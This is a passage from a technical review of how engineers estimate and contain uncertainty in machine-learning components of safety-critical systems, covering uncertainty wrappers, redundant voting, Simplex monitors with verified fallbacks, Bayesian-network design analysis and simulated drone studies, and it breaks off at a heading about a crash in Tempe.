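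The safety margin selector, which saved the most distance, needs a bound for every possible friction value, but the basic wrapper gives only one bound for one failure mode of one output. Engineers could calibrate several bounds, for example on the probability that the friction exceeds 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but each would need enough data of its own.

### Choosing the situations and updating the estimates

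A wrapper's decision tree finds its groups in the data, so it may overlook a condition that is dangerous but rare. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) instead uses hazard analysis and fault trees to identify the operating conditions that matter for safety. It then builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, that combines these conditions with the uncertainty in the data and the model. As the system observes its surroundings, the network updates the component's expected performance and its variance. The paper's example is object detection in a self-parking car.

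Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, have engineers divide the operating domain into situations in advance, such as every combination of weather and time of day. Their method keeps a separate estimate for each situation and updates it with results from the field. A component can supply such results in "shadow mode", in which it runs in the vehicle without influencing it. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated probability of success is

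(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting assumption of one success in two trials, which matters less as observations accumulate. If the system cannot determine which situation it was in, it divides the result between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there was an 80 per cent probability of rain and a 20 per cent probability of dry weather when a miss occurred, the miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

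Herd and colleagues applied this to a detector on a large set of American driving images. Across all conditions, the detector found 65 per cent of the people in the images. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 out of 22, which gives an estimate of 25 per cent. The overall figure doesn't show this drop because only 22 of the almost 25,000 people it covers were in those conditions.

With so few observations, the starting assumption still affects the estimate. A pessimistic assumption lowers it from 25 per cent to 22, and an optimistic one raises it to 28. All three figures are best estimates, whereas a wrapper would give an upper bound on errors. For the same 22 people, the upper bound on the miss rate at 99.9 per cent confidence would be about 96 per cent, compared with a best estimate of 75. The best estimate is enough for an engineer choosing where to collect more data, but a supervisor that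 checks whether the detector can be trusted has to use the bound.

Engineers who divide situations more finely soon run out of data. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have few observations or none. Coarser situations hide differences such as dark clothing at night. The method also gives old and new observations equal weight, so a decline in a detector's performance shows up slowly. It can't cover conditions missing from the list. Herd and colleagues have so far tried it only on single components.

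### Use in industry

There is little published evidence from industry. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with the automotive engineering company IAV, in which the partners applied an uncertainty wrapper to an existing AI component and trained IAV's staff in workshops. It gives no error rates and doesn't mention use in a vehicle on the road, so it shows that a company was interested enough to try the method, but not that the method made a product safer.

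Companies also lack a common standard for such estimates. Existing AI standards don't consider the subject in detail, according to *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a notice of a planned international specification from the British standards body BSI. ISO/IEC registered the project in August 2024 and lists it at an early stage of preparation. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month German project in which companies, researchers and standards bodies are contributing to the specification.

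Schneider and colleagues, who work at the institute that developed the wrapper, acknowledge that the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the system would take countermeasures too often. A car that slows down for every doubtful image would be of little use, and other drivers might not expect it to brake. As partial remedies, they suggest combining estimates over time and adjusting safety margins gradually. They still conclude that developers have no strong evidence that a machine-learning component will always work as intended, and should make other, redundant parts of the system responsible for safety.

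## Reducing the effect of uncertainty with redundant components, checks and fallbacks

Developers can also leave much of the component's uncertainty in place and design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does no harm. On this view, safety depends mainly on the architecture, which is the choice of parts and how they are connected. Serban argues in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* that this also lets more people contribute to the analysis. Improving a network takes machine-learning experts, but any system engineer can help answer the question "how much uncertainty can a system support?"

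### Three ways to divide the responsibility

Serban, who later surveyed software architects with Visser, sets out three options.

Developers can assign all responsibility for safety to components other than the machine-learning one. For example, if a planning network proposes an unsafe manoeuvre, the software that executes the plan checks other sensors, then delays the manoeuvre or chooses another path. The network then needs only simple protection, such as a spare copy or a watchdog, which detects when a program has stopped responding. This approach makes the executing software more complex.

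Developers can make safety depend only partly on the component. The system uses the component's output only if the reported confidence is high enough or the output passes checks that engineers can verify. Safety still depends on the component to avoid errors that these checks can't catch.

Engineers can also rely entirely on the machine-learning component for safety. Unlike accepting uncertainty, this requires them to verify every safety property of the component, and usually to choose a less powerful algorithm. Serban's example is a planner for a spacecraft so far from Earth that communication takes a very long time. Serban considers this option almost impossible at present for complicated tasks.

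### The gap between a model's accuracy and a safety target

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, argues for designing systems to stay safe when the model makes mistakes. The best image classifier it cites labels 97 per cent of test photographs correctly, while a common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone.

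The comparison is rough, because many classification errors are harmless and a system can tolerate far more errors in single images than in its final decisions, as Pai's runway-sign detector showed. The 97 per cent figure also comes from a 2019 paper. But even if a newer model made a hundredth as many errors, its error rate would still be 300,000 times too high.

Some errors will remain however good the model is, because some images are ambiguous. The National Academies committee adds that the usual safeguards will also make some errors. A learned component meant to keep a car out of fog will sometimes fail to recognise fog. Networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task, so a detector of unfamiliar objects can miss an object that is new in some other respect.

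In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich concludes that the system should detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup. The committee also wants developers to redesign learned components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. The National Academies warn that additional safeguards may not fully make up for a model whose performance has degraded.

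### Voting among three versions

The simplest redundant design runs three versions of a component on the same input and uses the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each version is wrong with probability p, and an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. There are three ways for exactly two versions to be wrong, each with probability p²(1 − p). All three are wrong with probability p³. The probability that at least two are wrong is therefore

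3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1 per cent, this is 0.0003 − 0.000002, or about 0.03 per cent, so the vote is wrong about 34 times less often than a single version.

Two wrong versions always agree on a yes-or-no question. When there are more possible answers, they may give different ones, and if no answer has a majority, the system can at least detect that something is wrong.

Engineers can also choose other rules for combining the answers. The following figures assume three pedestrian detectors, again with independent errors, that each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians and report a pedestrian who isn't there in 0.1 per cent of images.

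| When the system reports a pedestrian | Pedestrians missed, per 100,000 | False pedestrians, per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| One detector on its own | 1,000 | 100 |
| Any of the three detects one | 0.1 | 300 |
| At least two detect one | 30 | 0.3 |
| All three detect one | 2,970 | 0.0001 |

Only the majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms, which matters for SMIRK because either can injure someone. Two detectors would not be enough, because the system would have to brake when either one detects a pedestrian, which increases false alarms, or wait until both do, which increases misses. Serban notes that engineers use triple redundancy for systems that have no safe state.

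Voting alone does not close the gap that the National Academies describe. For a majority vote among three versions to reach an error rate of one in a billion, each version could be wrong in only about one in 55,000 cases. If each were wrong 3 per cent of the time, reaching that rate would take 17 versions. Both figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that experiments with conventional software have shown that engineers can't take this for granted.

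### What each kind of redundancy covers

Redundant components can protect only against faults that they don't all share, so the benefit depends on how they differ.

| What differs | Faults this can cover | Faults that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical copies) | A crash, overload or wrong setting in one copy | Every mistake the model makes |
| The model | A programming error or a weakness of one network design | Gaps and wrong labels in the shared training data |
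| The training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one data set | Images that don't contain enough information |
| The sensor | Darkness, glare or a dirty lens that affects one sensor | Situations that none of the developers considered |

Identical copies of a model keep predictions stable when one copy becomes "compromised, overloaded, or misconfigured", according to *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). The system can also detect a fault in one copy when the copies disagree about the same image. But the copies share all the model's mistakes, so they can agree and still be wrong. The nuclear industry has had this problem with conventional software. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience in which faults common to every identical copy were the main concern about shared failures, and describes diverse designs as the established defence.

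Two different networks trained on the same images can learn the same shortcut, such as relying on visible legs to recognise people. Training them on separately collected images helps, unless the collections have the same gap. Neither using different networks nor separating their training images helps if a pedestrian is invisible in the camera image. A lidar, which measures distances with its own laser light, may still detect that pedestrian in the dark. However, both the camera software and the lidar software may fail to handle a person lying on the road if nobody planned for that case.

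Having several types of sensor does not in itself make a system redundant. If the software needs the camera to identify an object and the radar to measure its distance, losing either sensor can disable the system. The driving-technology company Mobileye calls such sensors complementary. Its *AV safety demands true redundancy* describes putting the cameras in one channel and the radar and lidar in another, with each channel detecting everything the car needs to know about. This is the company's description of its own product, and it doesn't establish how often both channels fail together.

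### Partial checks

A check can be useful even if it catches only some errors. Serban gives the example of a drone that flies too high to meet birds. If its vision component reports a bird, the system reads the altimeter, a conventional instrument that engineers know how to verify. If the drone is above the altitude birds can reach, the system rejects the detection or takes further action, such as entering a fail-safe mode. The check relies on a reliable altitude reading and knowledge of how high birds fly, so engineers can design it without knowing how the network works.

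SMIRK's rule against flying pedestrians is the same type of check. Such checks catch impossible outputs, but they can't catch plausible errors or find an object that the network missed. Rejecting a detection can also be dangerous, because the "bird" at high altitude might be another drone with the wrong label. The system should therefore discard the label but still avoid the object.

Some checks correct the output instead of rejecting it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) discusses a method that enlarges the box a network draws around a detected object. The method's designers used the errors measured during development to calculate the smallest enlargement that guarantees the box contains the whole object. The car then keeps clear of the object even if the original box cut off part of it. The method has no effect on missed objects, because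 they have no box to enlarge, so Fenn and colleagues recommend combining it with measures such as a second detector that uses a different sensor.

### A monitor with a verified fallback

In a more ambitious design, called Simplex, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a simpler, verified controller can take over. Chow, Richmond and colleagues give the Boeing 777 as an example in *Certified Control*. Its main controller optimises flight over a wide range of conditions, and a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

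To decide when to switch, designers first define the safe region, the set of states with no collision or other unacceptable outcome. Within it they define a smaller recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The simple controller takes over at the boundary of the recovery region, because by the edge of the safe region it might be too late to recover.

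For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback could be to brake to a stop. The monitor must then switch before the distance d to the obstacle falls below

d = vτ + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve, and τ is the time between checks plus the time the brakes take to respond. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car has to start braking 31 metres away. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the distance is 56 metres.

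### What the monitor must be able to observe

To apply this rule, the monitor needs the car's speed, the grip of the road and the distance to the obstacle. Speed is easy to measure, and the designers can assume poor grip. Distance is harder to get, because the monitor has to find the obstacle first, and the developers gave that job to a neural network. If the monitor gets the distance from that network, it will overlook every obstacle that the network misses.

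Fenn and colleagues compare several places where a monitor could detect problems. If it checks the component's inputs, its designers have to know which inputs lead to wrong outputs. If it checks the outputs, they have to define a safe output, which is hard when the monitor has no information about the scene. A separate sensor could detect conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as low light, but only if the developers understand those conditions well enough.

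Engineers often need several of these safeguards. The safety-argument templates in Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) combine three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds that monitoring methods come from separate research communities and that each method covers only part of the risk.

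One solution is to give the monitor a simpler perception task. In the system that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on, a conventional lidar algorithm looks for solid obstacles and doesn't try to identify them. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + c,

where k and c depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. This gives the car a maximum safe speed, because it must be able to stop within the guaranteed distance. With made-up values of k = 0.02 and c = 0.2 metres, the algorithm would detect a one-metre obstacle from 40 metres away and a half-metre obstacle from only 15. With the braking figures above for a dry road, the car could drive at about 83 km/h if it had to stop for the taller obstacle, but only 48 km/h for the shorter one.

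The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### Avoiding needless stops

The older version of this system brakes to a halt for any obstacle that its lidar algorithm classifies as critical and the network has missed, even one in a neighbouring lane. In Bansal and colleagues' version, when the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the obstacle's location to the learned planner and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and otherwise performs the verified braking manoeuvre. The proof doesn't include replanning time, which in a real car would have to fit within the safety margin.

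Second, the safety layer uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using unverified outputs like this estimate. Bansal and colleagues argue that this use is acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other.

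That definition allows both functions to use the same camera and lidar data, so heavy rain could spoil both at once. The safety layer might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and ignore it. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a failure of both functions, and they calculate how the risk changes in that case. If each fault had an even chance of affecting the next function, the system would fail 75 per cent of the time with no safety layer, 50 per cent with the older one and 62.5 per cent with the new one. The new layer is therefore riskier than the older one in this case, in return for fewer needless stops.

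Chow and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor in a self-driving car cannot avoid this kind of compromise. A monitor should be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), "honest" (intervening only when there is a real danger) and "sound" (preventing harm across a wide range of typical conditions). An honest and sound monitor needs perception good enough to tell a snowflake from a motorcycle, which makes it too complex to verify. A simple lidar monitor that reacts to a few nearby reflections will stop the car in snow, while one that waits for many reflections may miss a motorcycle.

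### Why simplicity helps the calculation

Another advantage of a very simple second channel is that engineers might reasonably claim it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system uses hard-wired circuits and is simple enough that such a claim might be reasonable.

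Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The reactor protection fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it contains such a fault. Whether it does was settled when engineers built it, so a demand that defeats the complex channel doesn't make a fault in the simple one any more likely. Therefore

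P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is, say, 1 in 100, multiplying them shows that the protection fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Engineers could not multiply the two figures if p_B were the simple channel's failure rate, because a demand that is hard for one channel may also be hard for the other.

The engineers still have to estimate both probabilities, and the errors in their estimates may be related. For example, a misunderstood requirement could make both estimates too optimistic. The formula also covers only failures to shut down, and a second channel may cause more needless shutdowns.

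For a car, the complex channel could be a neural network. The simple channel would then need to be free of faults in everything it does, including any interpretation of sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby note that sensor processing can be a weak point even in aircraft with otherwise diverse systems. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings, and that algorithm had no diverse backup.

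### How aviation engineers choose an architecture

Fenn and colleagues examined whether established aircraft designs still work when one part is a neural network. Each design depends on a different assumption.

| Architecture | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The network performs the function alone | The network meets the full safety requirement |
| Monitor | A monitor blocks or flags wrong outputs | The aircraft can tolerate losing the function |
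| Backup | Another component takes over when the network reports a failure | The network can detect its own failures |
| Monitor and backup | A monitor detects the failure and switches to the backup | The monitor recognises failures, and switching is safe |
| Divided inputs | Different components handle different inputs | Each input goes to a component that can handle it |

The choice therefore depends partly on which failure is worse. A monitor alone suits a function that is dangerous when it goes wrong but can safely be switched off. If the aircraft can't do without the function, a backup alone may suit it better, but a network that is confidently wrong will not signal a failure. The two can also be combined, and Fenn and colleagues call the developed form of this combination runtime assurance. They find compelling evidence that it works in aviation but are less sure that it will work for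 neural networks.

A monitor and backup can let engineers develop the network to a lower standard. When a function needs level A, the strictest development level, current practice allows engineers to develop the complex component only to level C if the monitor and backup meet level A. They may take this reduction only once in the whole design. The monitor must detect every failure of the component under all operating conditions, and no failure of the component may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the monitor could satisfy the last condition, but they doubt that engineers can yet show that a network meets level C or that a monitor detects all the network's failures.

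Small design choices can undo the benefit. If the monitor receives images that the network's software has already cropped and adjusted, an error in that software could cause errors in both the monitor and the network, so engineers would have to develop it to level A as well. Fenn and colleagues suggest separating the processing that the monitor depends on from the routine preparation that only the network needs.

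They also think aviation regulators are unlikely to accept the designs by Groß and colleagues that shrink safety margins when estimated uncertainty is low, particularly for critical functions. Aviation's fail-safe principles require margins for unforeseen conditions, which a run-time uncertainty estimate may not reflect.

### When only one kind of method works

Serban points out that diverse components are difficult to use when only one class of algorithm is accurate enough for a task. For example, only neural networks recognise objects well. Serban argues that algorithms built in the same way share the same weaknesses, which makes redundancy with different methods "impossible".

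A redundant component doesn't have to perform the same task as the component it backs up. The lidar algorithm that Bansal and colleagues use can detect that something solid is ahead, which is enough to justify stopping, even though it can't recognise a pedestrian. Designers can often find a simpler task that is sufficient for safety.

Developers can't always back up a neural network with a different type of method. SMIRK, for example, is allowed to brake only for pedestrians, and a lidar couldn't easily distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic cone. To do that, the developers would need a second neural network, which could use different training data and a different sensor but would still be the same type of method.

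### Whether the checker could replace the component

A checker that could catch every error would have to know the right answer, so the system could use the checker instead of the network. Fenn and colleagues encounter this problem in a collision-avoidance system for drones. Neural networks handle most inputs, and a conventional lookup table takes over where they perform badly. To show that the design is safe, engineers need a correct table for the whole task, and that table could do the job without the networks. The networks don't make the system safer, but they are still useful because they use much less memory and power.

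A fallback can be safe without being good at the neural network's job. A car that brakes whenever its lidar detects an obstacle may avoid collisions, but it can't plan a route through traffic. The network can do the planning, so the fallback only has to limit the harm from the network's mistakes.

Another reply, from Chow and colleagues, is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In their design, the main controller must supply evidence that it is safe to keep driving. It selects lidar readings from the lane ahead, each of which shows an unobstructed line from the sensor to the point that reflected the laser. The monitor checks that the readings are authentic, lie beyond the stopping distance and cover the lane densely enough. An obstacle would block some of the lines and leave a gap in the readings.

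The controller can use complicated software to filter out reflections from snow, and the monitor doesn't rely on that software being correct. If the software discards too many readings, the evidence will have gaps and the monitor won't let the car continue. Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow.

This works because the sensor readings are direct physical evidence that the road is clear. It would not help with a pedestrian standing at the kerb, since no set of lidar readings can prove that the person will stay there.

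## Does uncertainty in the component reach the system?

A system can be hardly ever unsafe even if one of its components is wrong quite often, and a more accurate component can still cause an accident if its rare mistakes reach the brakes directly. The four views disagree partly about how much a component's uncertainty affects the system's behaviour. Pai's runway-sign calculation worked downwards, from an allowed rate of missed alerts to a limit on the network. Engineers can also work upwards, from the component's uncertainty through the other parts of the system to a decision.

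### How MUDD traces uncertainty to a decision

*Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) proposed a method for doing this while a system is still being designed, called MUDD (Modeling Uncertainty During Design). The paper's example is the software that interprets camera images in a self-driving car. This software detects objects, estimates how far away things are (depth estimation) and assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person (segmentation). A planner then uses the results to choose the next manoeuvre.

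The engineer first adds the sources of uncertainty to a diagram of the design. Each learned component has an epistemic source, for gaps in its training data, and a stochastic (aleatory) source, for noise in the surroundings. The diagram then becomes a Bayesian network in which every source and component is a node with either low or high uncertainty. Each node has a table that gives the probability that its uncertainty is high for each combination of states of the nodes that feed into it.

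Serban and colleagues filled in the tables by running trained networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they passed each image through the network repeatedly, with different parts randomly switched off each time, and recorded how much the answers varied. They took the aleatory uncertainty from the network's final layer. They counted an estimate as high if it exceeded the lowest uncertainty of any test example that the network got wrong. The probability of high uncertainty from each source is the share of test examples with a high estimate.

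In one design, each task has its own network. The tables for that design give these probabilities that a component is highly uncertain:

| Sources that are high | Object detection | Depth estimation | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aleatory only | 57% | 51% | 11% |
| Epistemic only | 41% | 47% | 42% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probability that the planner is highly uncertain is 0 if none of the three components is highly uncertain, 0.34 if one is, 0.66 if two are, and 1 if all three are.

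Now suppose that the aleatory uncertainty in depth estimation is high, and call this condition A. Let O, D and S be the states of object detection, depth estimation and segmentation. Then

P(planning high | A) = Σ P(planning high | O, D, S) · P(O) · P(D | A) · P(S),

summed over the eight combinations of O, D and S.

Suppose the depth network's epistemic uncertainty is high on 20 per cent of images, detection is uncertain on 20 per cent and segmentation is uncertain on 10 per cent. When aleatory uncertainty is low, depth estimation is uncertain on 0.2 × 0.47, or about 9 per cent of images, and planning on 13 per cent. When glare makes aleatory uncertainty high, depth estimation is uncertain on 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1, or about 61 per cent of images, and planning on 31 per cent. Depth uncertainty rises by about 52 percentage points, and planning uncertainty by about a third as much.

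### Separate networks or a shared one

In the alternative design, a single base network extracts image features for all three tasks, so one source of epistemic uncertainty affects every task. Each task still has its own source of aleatory uncertainty. In the Bayesian network for this design, uncertainty passes from detection to depth estimation, then to segmentation, and only then to the planner.

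Serban and colleagues set the aleatory uncertainty in depth estimation to high in two designs, one with separate networks and one with a shared network. Uncertain planning was about 10 per cent less probable with separate networks. They then varied the probability that this aleatory uncertainty makes depth estimation itself uncertain, from 0 to 1. Separate networks did better until the probability reached about 0.7, after which the shared network did. When they raised all the epistemic uncertainties at the same time, the shared network became the better design at a lower value.

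The tables show that the order reverses because planning is more sensitive to depth uncertainty in the separate design. With separate networks, depth estimation feeds directly into planning, so going from certain to uncertain depth raises the probability of uncertain planning by 32 to 34 percentage points. With the shared network, depth uncertainty reaches the planner only through segmentation, which becomes uncertain about 20 points more often, so the probability of uncertain planning can't rise by more than that. Planning starts out more uncertain in the shared design but eventually becomes more uncertain in the separate one as depth uncertainty increases.

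Serban and colleagues recommend separate networks for places such as a warehouse, where random disturbances are rare. Their advice for open roads is less clear. They consider it realistic that Cityscapes doesn't cover all driving scenarios, which would make epistemic uncertainty high and favour the shared network. They then argue that more training data can remove epistemic uncertainty, so low epistemic uncertainty, which favours separate networks, is the more realistic case. Whether more data would remove it depends on whether the data come from the conditions that were missing, as Young's example of places A and B showed.

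### What the 10 per cent means

The comparison is of the planner's uncertainty and does not show 10 per cent fewer collisions. The threshold alone can put measured uncertainty far above the error rate. Suppose that a network gets 30 of 1,000 images wrong, and that 400 images have a higher uncertainty than its most confident mistake. MUDD would treat the network as highly uncertain 40 per cent of the time, although it is wrong only 3 per cent of the time. Serban and colleagues count correct but uncertain outputs deliberately, because they want a safety-critical system to avoid uncertain decisions altogether. But a single confident mistake sets the threshold, and testing on more images can only lower it, so comparing two designs partly means comparing their most confident mistakes.

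Using only two levels also loses information. An estimate just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it, although the planner might handle the first easily.

The table for planning is another weak point. Serban and colleagues describe training networks for the three perception tasks but not a planner. In the separate design, the planner's probability of being uncertain is the share of its inputs that are uncertain. They appear to have chosen this rule, which assumes that an uncertain depth estimate matters as much as an uncertain detection, whatever the car is doing. A planner that slowed down whenever depth was uncertain would need a different table, and the crossover at 0.7 could move or disappear.

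The assumptions also favor the separate design somewhat. The diagram shows its three epistemic sources as independent, but all three networks learned from the same street scenes and probably share some gaps.

The printed formula for the query contains a mistake. It multiplies the nodes' probabilities but omits the planner's own table and the sum over unobserved states. Without that sum, the product gives the probability of one particular combination of states, which is much smaller than the probability of uncertain planning. The mistake probably did not affect the results, because a standard software library for Bayesian networks did the calculation.

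Finally, a Bayesian network can't contain loops, as Serban and colleagues acknowledge. In a car, the planner's decisions affect what the camera records next. If the car slows down because an object is unclear, it gets more images of the object before reaching it, and the uncertainty may disappear. MUDD treats every image as passing one way, from camera to planner, so it can't represent this recovery or the opposite case, in which a hesitant manoeuvre puts the car somewhere harder to interpret.

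MUDD can still show an architect which routes uncertainty can take and which table entries would change the choice of design, but it doesn't provide a probability of harm.

### Fault analysis with a place for the unknown

Another weakness of conventional fault trees is their strict logic, under which a given combination of faults either produces the unwanted event or doesn't. Gansch and Adee point out that the trees also focus on failures, and are poorly suited to a component that is working normally but isn't good enough. They replace the tree with a Bayesian network and combine it with evidence theory, a form of probability that can assign weight to a set of answers without dividing that weight among them.

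In the camera example, the epistemic uncertainty of 0.05 about a pedestrian is the weight given to "car or pedestrian" because the developers can't yet divide it between the two classes. The analysis also gives each wrong answer its own value, with 0.005 for "car" and 0.045 for "nothing detected".

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what the system does with the component's output. A car that brakes for both cars and pedestrians can leave the 0.05 unresolved, because it brakes either way. But SMIRK, an emergency brake that may react only to pedestrians, needs it resolved. The 0.045 matters for both systems, because neither can brake for an object it hasn't detected.

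The row for unknown objects has the largest effect. Unknown objects make up a tenth of everything in the camera's view, and the chain fails to detect about 70 per cent of them, compared with 4.5 per cent of cars and pedestrians. Overall, the chain misses roughly 11 per cent of objects, and well over half of those are unknown. If these illustrative figures were real, collecting more pictures of pedestrians would do little for a car that has to avoid every obstacle.

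Gansch and Adee worked through only the link from object to classification. They say the method can cover a complete system, but the tables grow quickly. A node with three inputs of four states each needs 64 rows, and one with six such inputs needs 4,096. Somebody has to supply a figure for every row, including rows for combinations that nobody has seen.

### Predicting the reliability of an architecture

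*Towards classes of architectural dependability assurance for machine-learning-based systems* (2020) argues that engineers should assess dependability at the level of the architecture, because better training can't deal with some sources of uncertainty, such as hardware failures. Scheerer's doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (2023), develops a way to do this by extending an existing tool that predicts the reliability of software from a model of its parts and connections.

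The tool already covered failures of hardware, networks and ordinary software. Scheerer added failures of a learned component, with a probability that depends on observable conditions such as brightness. Nobody can see during operation whether an answer is right, so these conditions serve as indirect evidence. If C stands for the conditions, U for how people use the system, and H for which hardware is working, then

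P(system succeeds | U, C) = Σ P(system succeeds | H, U, C) · P(H),

summed over the possible states of the hardware. The formula assumes that the conditions have no bearing on hardware failures.

The main test used two networks from a public competition run by the education company Udacity. Both predict a car's steering angle from camera images. Scheerer measured their errors on 5,614 images and on copies with added blur or changed brightness, then placed each network in the same model of a self-driving car's software.

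| Steering component | Component succeeds | Whole system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 93.56% | 91.70% |
| Rambo | 94.29% | 92.42% |
| Average of both | 95.61% | 93.72% |
| Hypothetical perfect component | 100% | 97.98% |

In every row, the system's figure is 0.98 times the component's. The model therefore treats every wrong steering prediction as a failure of the whole car, and assumes the other parts fail about 2 per cent of the time. Yet Scheerer introduces the method with an example of a harmless mistake, in which an automatic brake misses a car too far away to affect safety at that moment. The case study can't show how much of the component's uncertainty reaches the system, because its model assumes that all of it does. Better components do lead to better predicted systems in the case study, as they would with any constant multiplier.

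The success rates also depend on a chosen scale. Scheerer divided a component's error by 20 times the networks' average error, then subtracted the result from 1 to get its success rate. A component with average error therefore has a success rate of 95 per cent by definition. With 10 in place of 20, the rate would be 90 per cent. The average error was about 1.3 degrees of steering angle, and an error of that size may or may not take a car out of its lane.

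Comparisons between design options are more informative, because changing the scale affects all the options in the same way. Scheerer assumed that 30 per cent of images are blurred. By the thesis's figures, a filter that removed all the blur would raise Chauffeur's success rate from 93.56 to 93.70 per cent, while averaging its answers with Rambo's raises it to 95.61. An architect could see from this, before building the filter, that it is hardly worth the effort.

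The thesis also covers systems that adapt during operation. It represents their changing surroundings by giving each moment its own copy of the nodes in a Bayesian network, which is one way around MUDD's ban on loops. The number of possible states grows so fast that Scheerer doesn't expect the method to work for every system. The thesis therefore sorts systems into four classes: those engineers can analyse from the design alone, those they can analyse only with the help of a monitor, those they can analyse only afterwards, and those they can't analyse at all.

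### Erratic flights and unsafe flights

These models all depend on assumptions about what happens between the component and the system. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) instead observed how often uncertain behaviour and danger occurred together in more than 5,000 simulated drone flights. The drone ran PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with an obstacle-avoidance module.

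The study's "decision uncertainty" refers to the drone's behaviour, not to a model's estimate of its own error. A flight counts as uncertain if the module gives inconsistent instructions within a short time, for example by turning the drone one way and then back. The module plans the drone's path with a conventional algorithm, so the study is only indirect evidence about learned components.

A search program placed two box-shaped obstacles in the drone's way and kept moving them to make the flight harder. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 731 of the flights as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain, based on plots of the drone's path, and the majority vote decided each label. A flight was unsafe if the drone came within a metre of an obstacle, or within three metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision.

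| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Uncertain flights | 32 | 166 |
| Both unsafe and uncertain | 16 | 123 |
| Share of uncertain flights that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |
| Share of certain flights that were unsafe | 6% | 4% |
| Share of unsafe flights that were uncertain | 64% | 89% |

An uncertain flight was about nine times as likely to be unsafe as a certain one in the first set, and nearly nineteen times as likely in the second. But between a quarter and a half of the uncertain flights ended safely, because the drone hesitated and then found a way through. In 24 flights, the drone flew into danger without any sign of hesitation.

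Khatiri and colleagues also report that the two labels agreed on 87 per cent of flights in the first set and 89 per cent in the second. The first figure is no better than someone would get by calling every flight safe, since 164 of the 189 flights were safe.

They then trained a monitor to detect unusual patterns in the drone's heading. It identified uncertain flights well. In the first set, it gave warnings on 30 flights, and 27 of them were uncertain. It predicted danger much less well, because only 13 of the 30 flights were unsafe and it missed 12 of the 25 that were. A perfect detector of uncertainty would hardly have done better, with 16 unsafe flights among 32 warnings. On average, the monitor's warnings came more than 40 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. An early warning that is wrong half the time can still be useful if the response takes little effort, such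 as asking a pilot to look.

The association doesn't establish that hesitation causes danger. A narrow gap between two obstacles makes a drone hesitate and also brings it close to them, and the search program was designed to create such situations. For the first set, it also favoured obstacle positions where repeated flights took different paths. The same people assigned both labels from the same plots, so a wobbly path may have made a flight look riskier. The flights repeated 74 test layouts nine or ten times each, so the statistical ranges that Khatiri and colleagues calculate are too narrow. The tests had no wind, and nothing moved except the drone.

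### The crash in Tempe

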